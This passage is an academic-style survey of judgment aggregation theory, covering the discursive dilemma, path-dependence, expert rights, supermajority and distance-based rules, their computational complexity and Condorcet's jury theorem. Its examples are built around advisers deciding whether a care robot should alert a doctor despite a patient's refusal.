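| p, p→Oa, Oa | p, p→Oa | Oa | alerts the doctor | Adviser 1 |
| p, Oa, p→Oa | p, ¬Oa | ¬(p→Oa) | stays silent | Adviser 2 |
| p→Oa, Oa, p | p→Oa, ¬Oa | ¬p | stays silent | Adviser 3 |

Whoever sets the order therefore chooses which adviser the group will agree with. No order leads to the one remaining consistent view, that the patient is safe but the robot ought to call for another reason. *The Condorcet set* is named after a collection of consistent views and proves that a view belongs to it if and only if some order of majority votes leads to it. The size of this collection, which is three for the three advisers, reflects how much the order can matter.

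The order in the bottom row is the strangest, because the group derives a medical fact from two moral judgments. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives a political example. Three members of a government judge whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to accept the principle that they should take action against it if and only if it has them, and whether to take action. Two think there are no weapons, two accept the principle, and two want action. If the government votes on the weapons and the principle, it concludes that it should not act, but if it votes on the action and the principle, it concludes that the country has the weapons.

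Such reversals occur only when the majority judgments conflict. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, proves that two orders can lead to contradictory answers on some sentence if and only if the judgments that enter the process are inconsistent. For the three advisers, the order therefore matters in the same six of 64 profiles in which ordinary majority voting fails. In the other 58, every order gives the majority's judgments.

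Fixing the order in advance stops an operator from choosing it to get a preferred result, but advisers can still vote dishonestly. Suppose the group always votes on p first, then the rule, then Oa. Adviser 2 rejects the rule and wants the robot to respect the refusal, but can submit adviser 3's judgments instead of their own. The group then judges that the patient is safe, accepts the rule unanimously, and votes two to one against the alert, as adviser 2 wanted. Dietrich and List show that, with an odd number of voters, sequential majority voting resists both manipulation of the order and dishonest voting if no minimal inconsistent set has more than two members, and resists neither if some set is larger.

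### Why a group might start with its reasons

The main argument for the premise-based procedure is that it lets a group explain its decisions. List and Pettit give the example of a promotions committee, which has to judge whether a candidate is formally qualified, has enough experience and will work well with colleagues, and then whether to promote the candidate. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the committee could turn down someone who, in the opinion of a majority, meets each condition, and it could not then truthfully tell the candidate which condition they had failed to meet.

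The patient's daughter is in a similar position. If the group has voted on p and the rule, she can learn why the robot called the doctor and challenge the decision, for instance by showing that the symptoms have a harmless cause. The group would then have to withdraw p and the argument for the alert that depends on it. If the group had voted only on Oa, she could dispute only the number of votes.

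Later cases provide another argument. According to Mongin, Kornhauser and Sager were at first mainly interested in whether courts remain consistent over time. He imagines a fourth judge who must draw on the separate rulings of three earlier judges, and asks whether the fourth should use only their verdicts or also their answers on the issues. The robot's operator faces this question when another patient refuses help a week later. If the record contains only "no alert", the operator cannot tell whether the robot stayed silent because the symptoms were mild or because patients may refuse help. A judgment on the rule would apply to the new patient too.

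These arguments show that groups often need official reasons, but not that they should always derive their decisions from votes on those reasons. Even for courts, Kornhauser and Sager admitted that they had "no clear understanding" of how to proceed when the paradox arises (quoted in *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues*, 2010).

### What counts as a premise

Legal doctrine specifies which issues a court must decide before it reaches a verdict. List and Pettit point out that outside the law, nothing marks some sentences as premises and others as conclusions. The premises must be logically independent, so that votes on them cannot produce a contradiction, but several sets of sentences usually meet this requirement. One person may find it easier to judge the parts of a compound sentence, while another may be more confident about the compound and adjust their judgments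 of the parts to fit.

People often use moral principles to judge cases, and also revise their principles in light of cases. An adviser may accept that serious danger justifies calling the doctor, then consider this patient, who understands the danger and has calmly refused help. If calling still seems clearly wrong, the adviser may conclude that the rule is mistaken. John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state people reach after adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until they fit together. The premise-based procedure allows reasoning only from principles to cases.

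List shows that a single person can face the same problem. Imagine someone who finds each of these claims plausible when considering it alone:

- Young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school.
- If so, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- National service reduces youth crime.
- If so, national service is justifiable.

If this person starts with freedom and lets earlier conclusions bind later ones, they conclude that national service is unjustifiable and have to reject the claim that reducing crime would justify it. Starting with crime leads to the opposite conclusion, which puts reducing crime ahead of young people's freedom. Both routes use only valid inferences. But someone who notices the conflict can go back and ask which of the four claims is least convincing. The majority judgments of the care robot's advisers conflict in the same way, but none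 of the advisers has inconsistent beliefs to repair.

Giving priority to earlier judgments makes most sense when those judgments are more basic, or when reversing them would cause problems, as with legal precedents and public promises. List also mentions the opposite policy, in which a group accepts its newest judgment and revises older ones. If the robot's advisers accepted p, then the rule, then ¬Oa, they would have to give up either p or the rule. List leaves open how to choose between them, and the vote counts don't favor either one, because each passed by two to one.

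There is a good reason to decide p before Oa. Whether the patient is in serious danger depends on her body, not on what the robot ought to do, even if people disagree about how much danger counts as serious. That rules out deriving p from the other two judgments, but it does not settle whether to decide the rule before Oa. Someone who trusts general principles will favour deciding the rule first, which leads the robot to call, while someone who trusts judgments about particular patients will favour deciding Oa first, which leads it not to call.

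### When everyone rejects the conclusion

In the robot's case, adviser 1 agrees with the result of the premise-based procedure, but in List and Pettit's example of the worker-owned firm, nobody agrees with the result. The workers will give up a pay rise for a safety guard if and only if the three conditions in the table hold.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
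|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

A vote on the reasons commits the firm to the sacrifice, but the workers could protect their unanimous decision against it by voting on the sacrifice first. They would then accept that the danger is serious and that the guard works. To remain consistent, the firm would have to declare the loss of pay unbearable, although two of the three workers think they could bear it. Taking the reasons in a different order would not change the decision, but the firm's official explanation would instead be that the danger is not serious or that the guard does not work.

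A group can run into this problem even if it chooses no premises and just decides questions as they come up. In another example from List, a government has a two-thirds majority for higher spending on each of education, health care and defence. Its members all oppose raising taxes but accept that the three increases together would require it. If the government decides on taxes last, it has to raise them, and if it decides on taxes first, it has to reject whichever spending increase comes up last.

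List reports a theorem by Mongin that limits when a group can be required to accept whatever all its members accept. The theorem weakens independence so that it applies only to atomic sentences, which often serve as premises. For a certain class of agendas, dictatorships are still the only rules that meet this weaker condition, respect unanimity and always produce consistent and complete judgments. On those agendas, a group that votes on atomic premises has to risk rejecting something all its members accept.

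How bad this is depends on why the members agree. Worker 1 opposes the sacrifice only because of a belief that the guard will not work. Both colleagues disagree, and worker 1 would support the sacrifice after accepting their view. Worker 2 would likewise change sides after accepting the others' view of the danger. The agreement would end if the workers learned from each other, so it is weak evidence that the sacrifice is a mistake. Which procedure is more often correct depends on how reliable the workers are on each question.

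But besides being a way of finding the truth, the vote decides whether the workers would spend their own money, and a refusal is just as binding when people have different reasons for it. The legislators who all wanted to protect a natural habitat also had different reasons, and it would be absurd to leave the habitat unprotected because no single reason had a majority.

The reasons for a unanimous judgment therefore matter most when they are factual claims that the members could check, and less when each member decides what to value or what burden to accept. In the firm's vote, the danger and the guard are questions of fact, but List and Pettit's last condition is that the loss be bearable for the members individually. If worker 3 rejects that condition because of debts at home, it makes little sense for two colleagues to outvote worker 3. It may be better to let different people decide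 different questions.

### The doctor and the ethicist

Suppose the operator replaces the three advisers with a doctor and an ethicist. The doctor decides whether the patient is in serious danger, and the ethicist decides whether serious danger would oblige the robot to call. They agree that the robot should respect any judgment they share. Their judgments are as follows.

| | p | p→Oa | Oa |
|---|---|---|---|
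| Doctor | yes | no | no |
| Ethicist | no | yes | no |
| Group | yes, by the doctor's right | yes, by the ethicist's right | no, by unanimity |

Each expert is consistent, but the group again accepts p and p→Oa while rejecting Oa. Replacing majority votes with experts has therefore not removed the contradiction.

Dietrich and List (2008), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, prove that this conflict is general. They call a person decisive on a sentence if the group accepts it exactly when that person does. Their theorem combines universal domain with two further conditions:

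- Minimal rights: at least two people are each decisive on at least one sentence and its negation.
- Unanimity principle: the group accepts every sentence that all its members accept.

The theorem also requires the questions to be connected. Two sentences x and y are conditionally dependent if one can choose either x or ¬x, choose either y or ¬y, and find a set of sentences on the agenda that is consistent with each choice separately but not with both together. An agenda is connected if every two sentences on it are conditionally dependent. Dietrich and List prove that if an agenda is connected, no aggregation rule that always produces consistent judgments meets all three conditions. If the agenda is not connected, some such rule does.

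For p and p→Oa, Y can be {¬Oa}, because an adviser can consistently accept ¬Oa together with either sentence but not with both. The other pairs on the robot's agenda pass the same test, so the agenda is connected even though it is not path-connected. The unanimity rule that avoided the dictatorship theorem on this agenda does not help here, because it gives neither expert the final say.

As in the example, suppose one person is decisive on x and another on y, and choose Y as in the definition. Let the first person accept the chosen version of x together with Y, and the second accept the chosen version of y together with Y. Everyone else can side with either of them. The group must accept both choices because of the two rights, and all of Y because of unanimity, so its judgments are inconsistent.

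The theorem does not require anonymity or complete collective judgments, and it requires independence only for the questions on which someone has a right. A group therefore cannot avoid it by using a premise-based or sequential procedure for the remaining questions. Replacing the two experts with a medical team and an ethics committee would not help either, because Dietrich and List prove the same result for two groups with no members in common, even if each group can decide its question only when all its members agree.

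### Sen's liberal paradox

The theorem generalises a result that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. In Sen's example, Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either Lewd reads it, Prude reads it, or nobody does. They rank these possibilities as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

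Lewd would most like Prude to have to read the book, but would rather read it than leave it unread. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let it corrupt Lewd. If each may decide whether to read the book or leave it unread, society must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both rank "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", and respecting this shared preference makes society's ranking circular.

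Sen concluded that even very limited individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer one option to another if everyone does. Dietrich and List derive his result as they derived Arrow's theorem, by treating rankings as judgments. These judgments form a connected agenda, so their own theorem applies.

The two examples have the same logical form but involve different kinds of rights. Lewd and Prude have liberal rights, which protect decisions about their private lives. The doctor and the ethicist have expert rights, which the group grants them for their knowledge. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) adds questions such as whether the speaker can lift a book, which only one agent can settle because only that agent can perform the action, and says it is unclear how a group should combine such judgments with ordinary ones. *Expert Classification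 Aggregation* (2024) finds a similar conflict when groups sort objects into categories, because no method can both respect unanimous classifications and give experts the final say in their own fields.

### Ways out

The conflict disappears if at least one person adopts the others' judgments on the questions assigned to them. If the doctor defers to the ethicist on the rule, the doctor accepts p and p→Oa, and so must also accept Oa. The group can then adopt the doctor's judgment set, which agrees with both experts on their own questions and contains everything that all members accept.

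Withholding judgment can also help. A doctor who accepts p but takes no position on the rule or on Oa leaves the group free to follow both experts. Dietrich and List prove that one such person is enough, provided that the experts' rights cannot conflict. They can conflict if the rule uses the ordinary arrow, because rejecting p→Oa entails p. If the doctor thinks the patient is safe and the ethicist rejects the rule, their two rights alone lead to a contradiction. An operator who divides the questions this way should write the rule as O(a|p), which the ethicist can reject without making a diagnosis.

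The operator cannot count on either attitude. It would be safer to give people rights only over questions that have no bearing on each other, whatever else the group accepts. For example, one person could decide whether the patient is in danger and another whether the robot ought to water the plants. Dietrich and List compare this to a society in which everyone lives on a separate Robinson Crusoe island. But this arrangement doesn't suit the operator, who consults a doctor and an ethicist because their answers bear on the same decision.

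If none of this works, the group has to limit someone's right or overrule a unanimous judgment. There is a good argument for overruling the doctor and the ethicist. The doctor opposes the alert because of a moral judgment and the ethicist because of a medical one, so each relies on an opinion outside their own field. If their expertise was a good reason to divide the questions, it is also a good reason to discount this agreement and alert the doctor.

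The strength of this argument depends on how much expertise the ethicist has. Dietrich and List say that for factual questions, the choice between expert rights and unanimity depends on which is better at finding the truth, and therefore on how competent the experts and the others are. It is much less clear that anyone is an expert on whether danger justifies overriding a refusal. If the ethicist holds the post but has no more moral expertise than the doctor, the doctor's moral view deserves as much weight, and their shared "no" is harder to dismiss.

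Sen defended overruling unanimity when it conflicts with liberal rights. One argument for this is that the shared preference may rest on motives that disregard other people's rights. Lewd and Prude agree that Prude should be the one to read the book only because each cares about what the other reads. The economist Julian Blau called such preferences "meddlesome". But this argument does not cover every conflict involving a liberal right.

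Suppose the patient has the final say on whether the robot ought to call, since it is her care, and the doctor still decides whether she is in serious danger. Both accept p→Oa. The doctor also accepts p and Oa, while the patient thinks she is safe and rejects both. Respecting their rights and the shared rule again gives p, p→Oa and ¬Oa. Neither person is meddling, and the patient accepts the rule only because she thinks it does not apply to her.

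Limiting the doctor's right would mean recording that the patient is safe because she does not want help, which is the worst option. The group could instead replace the shared rule with one that makes an exception for refusals, or it could limit the patient's right. Dietrich and List cite a proposal by Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees that rights can give way to other considerations, with a threshold that depends on the right and the context. On that view, the patient's refusal could settle the matter when she risks a bad night, but not when she is likely to die before morning.

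## Supermajorities, open questions and compromise rules

A group can depart from majority voting by giving certain people the final say on certain questions, or by keeping every vote equal and requiring more than a bare majority.

### Requiring more than a majority

Under a supermajority rule, the group accepts a sentence only if the share of advisers who accept it exceeds a fixed quota. The same quota applies to the sentence and its negation, so the group may accept neither. List explains that if the largest minimal inconsistent set on the agenda has k members, any quota of at least (k−1)/k keeps the group's judgments consistent.

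If the group's judgments were inconsistent, they would include a minimal inconsistent set of at most k sentences. Fewer than 1/k of the advisers reject any one of these sentences. Just as three majorities of more than two thirds always share a member, at least one adviser must therefore accept the whole set, which no consistent adviser can do.

The largest minimal inconsistent set on the care robot's agenda is {p, p→Oa, ¬Oa}, so each sentence needs more than two thirds of the votes to pass. In the original example, exactly two thirds of the advisers accept each of the three sentences. Neither these sentences nor their negations pass, so the robot receives an empty list. If exactly two thirds were enough, all three sentences would pass and the list would again be inconsistent.

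Larger groups settle more questions, but they can still leave the important one open. In a hypothetical group of ten advisers, four share the views of adviser 1, three those of adviser 2 and three those of adviser 3. Seven accept that the patient is in serious danger (p), seven accept the rule that, if so, the robot ought to alert the doctor, and six reject the conclusion that it ought to do so (Oa). The group accepts p and the rule but has no judgment on Oa.

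The robot could infer Oa by itself without risking inconsistency, because a consistent set stays consistent when its consequences are added. But it would then call the doctor against the judgment of six of the ten advisers, as it might under the premise-based procedure. The verdict on Oa would also no longer depend only on the votes on Oa.

The quota also rises as the questions become more connected. If the advisers rank m acts, the largest minimal inconsistent set is a cycle of m comparisons. Each comparison therefore needs more than two thirds of the votes when there are three acts, and more than nine tenths when there are ten. In the worker-owned firm, where the three conditions together settle whether to give up the pay rise, the quota is three quarters. None of the conditions passes, but the unanimous refusal does, so the firm follows its workers' wishes without an official reason for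 doing so.

List thinks that bodies with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, may well adopt supermajority rules. He says these rules risk stalemate, since a small minority can block any judgment. With 100 advisers, 34 can prevent a judgment on Oa, and the robot then follows the default its operator has set. If the default is silence, 66 advisers who want the alert lose to 34 who don't. That may be the right policy for a patient who has refused help, but choosing the default is a moral decision that the operator makes before anyone votes.

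### Leaving questions open but drawing the consequences

A group gains very little by leaving some questions open if it also accepts everything that follows from its judgments and insists on independence.

Under an oligarchy, the group accepts exactly what every member of a fixed panel of advisers accepts. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with a panel of one. Gärdenfors, the philosopher who objected to completeness, found that for certain agendas, only oligarchies satisfy the conditions when deductive closure replaces completeness. Dietrich and List, and separately Dokow and Holzman, extended this result to the path-connected agendas of the dictatorship theorem, with the other conditions unchanged.

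The proof of Arrow's theorem for the three acts shows why. Its first three steps use only consistency and deductive closure, and they still lead to a smallest winning set of advisers that every other winning set contains. The proof needs completeness only at the end, where the group must accept the opposite judgment if the supporters of "waiting is better than alerting the doctor" lose. This lets a single member of the smallest winning set decide every comparison. Without completeness, both sides can lose, and a judgment passes only if every member of that set supports it.

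In Condorcet's example, the first two advisers agree only that calling the family is better than waiting, and there is no comparison on which all three agree.

The robot's original agenda is not path-connected, so it allows some other independent rules. But if the group must also use the same criterion for every sentence, the same argument shows that only oligarchies are possible. If the group must also treat its advisers equally, the panel contains all of them, and the group accepts only what is unanimous. Consulting more people can then only shorten the list of judgments the robot has to work with. Supermajority rules avoid this result because they do not guarantee deductive closure, as the example of the ten advisers showed.

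### When the advisers form a line

Majority voting needs no repair if the advisers can stand in a line with the supporters of each sentence on one side and its opponents on the other. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls such a profile unidimensionally aligned. The order has to be the same for all sentences, but the dividing point can differ. Five advisers might line up like this:

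| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| p→Oa | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Oa | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The majority agrees with the third adviser on every question because the third adviser is in the middle of the line. The supporters of any sentence are all at one end, so if the person in the middle accepts it, everyone on at least one side of them does too, and together they form a majority. If the person in the middle rejects the sentence, a majority rejects it for the same reason. The group's judgments are therefore the same as those of one consistent person.

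With an even number of people, the group accepts what the middle two both accept, and leaves a question open only when the votes on it are tied. List also proves that, on the agenda p, q, p∧q, majority voting is the only anonymous and systematic rule whose judgments are consistent, deductively closed and complete except for ties on all aligned profiles.

List suggests that alignment can arise when people agree on what they disagree about. They might place themselves on a scale from "most liberal" to "most conservative", with a threshold for each sentence at which opinion changes. The five advisers can be ordered in this way, from most reluctant to intervene to most ready. The first two would respect a refusal even in an emergency, the third would call because the patient is in danger, and the last two would call even for a patient they think is safe.

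The group adopts the third adviser's full set of judgments, which none of the other four shares. This result may surprise them, but it does not make the third adviser a dictator, because a different profile could put someone else in the middle.

Alignment is also a stricter condition than majority voting requires. On the robot's agenda, it fails as soon as the group contains the views of all three original advisers. People who reject p, people who reject the rule and people who accept Oa would each have to stand at one end of the line, which has only two ends. If 99 advisers shared adviser 1's views, one shared adviser 2's and one shared adviser 3's, the profile would not be aligned, but majority voting would still return the judgments of the 99.

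List describes a more general condition, value restriction, which requires every minimal inconsistent set to contain two sentences that no individual accepts together. On this agenda, it excludes the same profiles. Both conditions fail because the three advisers disagree about the patient's health and about the force of a refusal, and there is no reason to expect a person's view on one to predict their view on the other.

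### How often majorities contradict themselves

If an operator cannot count on alignment, the risk of a contradiction depends on how opinions are distributed, which List relates to the advisers' reliability. On the agenda p, q, p∧q, suppose p and q are both true, and each adviser has a 60 per cent chance of judging each of them correctly, independently of the other question and of the other advisers. In a large group, about 60 per cent will accept p and about 60 per cent will accept q, but only about 36 per cent will accept both, so the majority will almost certainly accept p and q while rejecting p∧q. The risk disappears in large groups if the chance of a correct judgment on each question is above √0.5, or about 71 per cent, because a majority then accepts both.

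The assumption that an adviser's judgments on p and q are independent matters a great deal. If people who are right about p are always right about q, no contradiction can occur. Real advisers' judgments are probably partly correlated, since someone who cares strongly about safety may be quicker both to see danger and to think it justifies a call.

List's calculations also give every adviser the same probabilities. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, drop this assumption. In their model, an imaginary opponent chooses each adviser's probabilities from a given list to make a contradiction as likely as possible, and the votes are then drawn at random according to those probabilities. In a second calculation, the opponent makes a contradiction as unlikely as possible. The model covers any number of premises, any conclusion that depends on them and any quotas,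 provided every combination of judgments on the premises has at least some minimum probability.

They prove that for both opponents, the probability of a contradiction behaves in one of four ways as the number of people n grows. It is zero, it falls exponentially, it falls in proportion to 1/√n, or it stays above some fixed positive level. For majority voting on p, q and p∧q, two of their examples show how much depends on the list:

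- Each person accepts both premises with a probability of 64 or 70 per cent, and the other three combinations are equally likely. The probability of a contradiction falls exponentially, even if the opponent tries to cause one.
- Each person is either equally likely to hold any of the four combinations, or has a 4 per cent chance of rejecting both premises and a 32 per cent chance of each other combination. The probability stays above a fixed level, even if the opponent tries to prevent a contradiction.

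Liu and Xia tested their theorem on simulated votes. They explain that real data are scarce because many groups that face this problem, such as courts, decide rarely, in private and on high-stakes matters. An operator can therefore learn from these results which patterns of opinion are dangerous, but not how common those patterns are among people who judge moral questions.

### The nearest consistent set

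Distance-based rules choose the best compromise when majorities conflict, rather than trying to avoid the conflict. Gabriella Pigozzi introduced them to judgment aggregation in 2006, drawing on work in computer science about merging sets of beliefs. The usual version measures disagreement by Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two judgment sets differ. It chooses the consistent and complete judgment set with the smallest total distance to the advisers' judgment sets.

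| Possible judgment set | Distance to adviser 1 | Distance to adviser 2 | Distance to adviser 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, p→Oa, Oa | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p, ¬(p→Oa), ¬Oa | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| ¬p, p→Oa, ¬Oa | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| ¬p, p→Oa, Oa | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The rule eliminates the set that no adviser holds but leaves the three advisers tied, so it still doesn't determine whether the robot should call.

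Accepting the majority judgment on a question adds one point to the total for each person in the minority, and rejecting it adds one point for each person in the majority. If the majority judgments are consistent, the rule returns them. Otherwise, it reaches a consistent result by overruling the majorities with the smallest combined margin. Here every majority has a margin of one vote, so overruling any one of them adds the same amount to the total.

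Larger groups often have unequal margins. In a group of seven advisers, three might agree with adviser 1, two with adviser 2 and two with adviser 3. Majorities of five to two then accept p and the rule, while a majority of four to three rejects Oa. The compromise rule overrides the narrowest majority, so the robot calls the doctor. The totals for the four sets, in the order of the table, are 8, 10, 10 and 11.

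The tie between the original three advisers reflects the symmetry of their judgments rather than a quirk of Hamming distance. If the rule is written as O(a|p), seven of the eight combinations of answers are consistent. Each of p, O(a|p) and ¬Oa then has two supporters, and each adviser rejects exactly one of them. Choosing one adviser's judgments means favouring either that person or the two questions on which the majority prevails. Only one consistent and complete judgment set treats all three questions alike. In that set, which overrules all three majorities, the patient is safe, danger would not require an alert, and the robot ought to alert the doctor anyway.

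The operator therefore needs another way to break the tie. A lottery among the three sets would leave the robot silent two times out of three. Giving priority to p and the rule would turn the method back into a premise-based procedure. A more sensible way is to compare the two mistakes, an unwanted visit from a doctor and a missed emergency, but that comparison is another moral judgment that the advisers have not voted on.

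The result also depends on how the agenda is written. Suppose the operator adds the sentence "it would be wrong for the robot not to alert the doctor", and all the advisers treat it as another way of saying Oa. A disagreement about the alert now counts twice. The total for adviser 1's judgments rises to 6, while the totals for the other two advisers rise only to 5. This rules out the alert, although no adviser has changed their mind. Because the method counts every sentence equally, whoever drafts the agenda can give an issue more weight by giving it more sentences.

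### Compromises that protect the minority

A small total can hide a large disagreement with one person. Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, object that a strong enough majority can cancel out a minority's views, and they mention the aggregation of moral choices as a case where this may be wrong. They define two alternatives:

- The maximin property: no other consistent judgment set would make the greatest distance between the outcome and any person smaller.
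- The equity property: no other consistent judgment set would make the greatest difference between two people's distances from the outcome smaller.

An example with two people who judge six questions shows that the two properties clash. The questions are connected so that only four combinations of answers are consistent. In the table, 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no". One person's judgments are 110000 and the other's are 001100.

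| Possible outcome | Distance to 110000 | Distance to 001100 | Greatest distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110000 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 001100 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 010000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 111111 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Maximin requires 010000 and equity requires 111111, so no rule can have both properties.

The example also counts against equity, which achieves equality here by making the outcome worse for everyone, since 111111 is further from both people than 010000 is. Botan and colleagues suggest that this could suit a kindergarten teacher choosing toys who wants to prevent envy, even if the children get toys that none of them really likes. Equity is much harder to defend for moral judgments, because an adviser who thinks the group has made a moral mistake has no reason to be glad that it has also rejected more of a colleague's judgments.

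Requiring equity can even override a unanimous judgment. Suppose the agenda is p, q, p∧q, and one adviser accepts all three sentences while another accepts only q. The only consistent outcome equally distant from both advisers is to accept p and reject the other two, which differs from each adviser's judgments on two sentences. The group then rejects q, the only sentence on which the advisers agreed.

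For the three original advisers, maximin leaves the same three sets tied, each with a greatest distance of 2. Equity leaves all four sets tied, since the difference is 2 in every row. If the rule has the form O(a|p), equity selects a single set, but that set contradicts all three majorities, and each adviser disagrees with it on exactly two questions.

Maximin is easier to defend, but it ignores how many people hold each view. If 99 more people with the judgments 110000 joined the example above, the outcome would still be 010000. This protects a thoughtful minority from a complacent majority, but it also lets a single adviser with cruel views pull the outcome as far as a hundred others can. Machines that look for a middle ground between moral views have the same problem, because the middle depends on which extreme views are included.

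### Dishonest votes

Compromise rules give up independence, so advisers can sometimes gain by misreporting their judgments. In the earlier example, the votes of seven advisers led to an alert. Suppose the operator instead resolves ties in favour of silence, and one of the two people who agree with adviser 3 wants the robot to stay silent. If that person submits adviser 2's judgments, the first two sets in the table tie with totals of 8, and the robot doesn't call.

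The new outcome matches the adviser's judgment about the alert, but it also records that the patient is in danger and that danger would not require a call, both of which the adviser believes are false. The old outcome also differed from their true judgments on two of the three questions. The adviser therefore gains if only the alert matters to them, but not if all three questions matter equally.

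Botan and colleagues use the second standard, under which people want the outcome to be as close as possible to their own judgments overall. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever bring the outcome closer to their own judgments by lying. They prove that no rule with the maximin property or the equity property is strategyproof. For example, suppose the consistent judgment sets are 000000, 110000, 111000 and 111111, and two people hold 000000 and 111000. Both properties require the outcome 110000, which differs from the first person's judgments on two questions and from the second person's on one. If the second person exaggerates and submits 111111, both properties require 111000, which matches that person's true judgments.

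Maximin and equity differ in whether two cruder tactics can work: staying away from the vote, and submitting the opposite of one's judgment on every question. Neither tactic can benefit anyone under the maximin rule that returns every set whose greatest distance from any person's submitted judgments is smallest, but both can succeed under equity. In one case with five questions, the consistent sets are 00000, 00110, 01110, 10000 and 11111. One person holds 00000 and the other holds 01110. If both vote honestly, equity requires 00110, which differs from the first person's judgments on two questions. If the first person instead submits 11111, the opposite of their judgments, equity requires 10000, which differs from their true judgments on only one question.

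Exaggeration, which works against both egalitarian properties, is also possible when the voters are rule systems. A manufacturer that knows how the robot combines these systems could write guidelines more extreme than the behaviour it wants, so that the compromise produces that behaviour.

### The cost of computing a compromise

Anyone can compare the four judgment sets on the robot's agenda by hand. An agenda with 50 questions can have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of answers, more than a quadrillion, so a computer needs a better method than checking them all.

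A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) shows that computing the outcome of a uniform quota rule is in P, since the computer only has to count votes. The paper shows the same for the premise-based procedure in the form it studies.

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer given the right evidence. One such problem is whether a consistent judgment set exists with a total distance of at most K. The evidence is the judgment set and an assignment of truth values that makes its sentences true. No known method always finds this evidence quickly.

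A program can find the smallest possible total by asking this question repeatedly and halving the range each time. For 100 advisers and 50 questions, the total lies between 0 and 5,000, so asking 13 times is enough. The class Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly with a number of NP questions that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* proves that computing the distance-based outcome is complete for this class, so it is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

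According to Botan and colleagues, the yes-or-no version of the maximin rule is equally hard, and finding an outcome under equity is as hard as the corresponding problems that ask for a solution. The egalitarian rules remain hard even when the questions are logically independent. Minimising the total distance is then ordinary majority voting, which is easy to compute, but deciding whether some judgment set is equally far from every person's judgments is still as hard as any problem in NP.

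It is unclear whether the same difficulty would discourage dishonest voting. For equity, Botan and colleagues show that, under one way of comparing tied outcomes, deciding whether a person can gain by lying belongs to Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains the problems where a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer if it also has a solver for NP problems. The result sets only an upper limit on the difficulty, and their paper leaves open whether the decision is actually that hard. Even a proof that it is would concern the worst cases, so an operator could not rely on it to keep a particular vote honest.

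The compromise rules can still be used despite these classifications. Botan and colleagues express equity in answer set programming, in which a program describes the conditions for a solution and a general solver searches for it. Such solvers typically work well on problems at the level of Θ₂ᵖ. Once a program describes the advisers and the logical connections, the equity rule takes five lines. A sixth line tells the solver to prefer, among equally fair outcomes, those whose greatest distance from any adviser's judgments is smallest. For the care robot with its original rule p→Oa, this line eliminates the set that no adviser holds and leaves the three advisers' sets tied.

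## Whether a majority's moral judgment is evidence of moral truth

A group may combine its members' moral judgments to treat the members fairly or to find out what is right. If the operator gives each adviser one vote because each has an equal claim to a say, the result is legitimate whichever way the vote goes. If the operator instead consults three advisers because three are less likely to be mistaken than one, the vote is an attempt to find the truth.

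These aims can require different procedures. Suppose a nurse judges correctly 90 per cent of the time whether a patient is in serious danger, and two laymen do so 60 per cent of the time, all independently. A majority vote among the three is right only about 79 per cent of the time, because the laymen sometimes outvote the nurse when she is right. An operator who cared only about the truth would follow the nurse alone. Drawing lots to choose whose judgment to follow would be perfectly fair, but right only 70 per cent of the time.

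Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption of this approach. For some decisions, the right outcome may be whatever a proper procedure produces. But Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, observe that people who lose a vote often accept the decision as legitimate and still think it wrong. If the group voted for the alert, adviser 2 could accept the count and still think the alert was wrong.

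### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet, who described the voting paradox, also gave the best-known argument for trusting majorities. His jury theorem of 1785 makes these assumptions:

- One of two answers is correct, and which one it is does not depend on the vote.
- Each voter has the same probability p of judging correctly, and p is above one half but below 1.
- Whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are.
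- Everyone votes for the answer they believe to be correct.

For any odd number n of voters above one, the majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as n grows. That probability is

P(M) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n+1)/2 to k = n.

Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. For three voters with p = 0.7, the sum is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784.

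Voters who are each only slightly better than chance can form a highly reliable majority. Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, gives the example of 100 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time. Their majority is right about 85 per cent of the time, and with 600 voters it is right more than 99 per cent of the time. But if each of the 600 were right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time.

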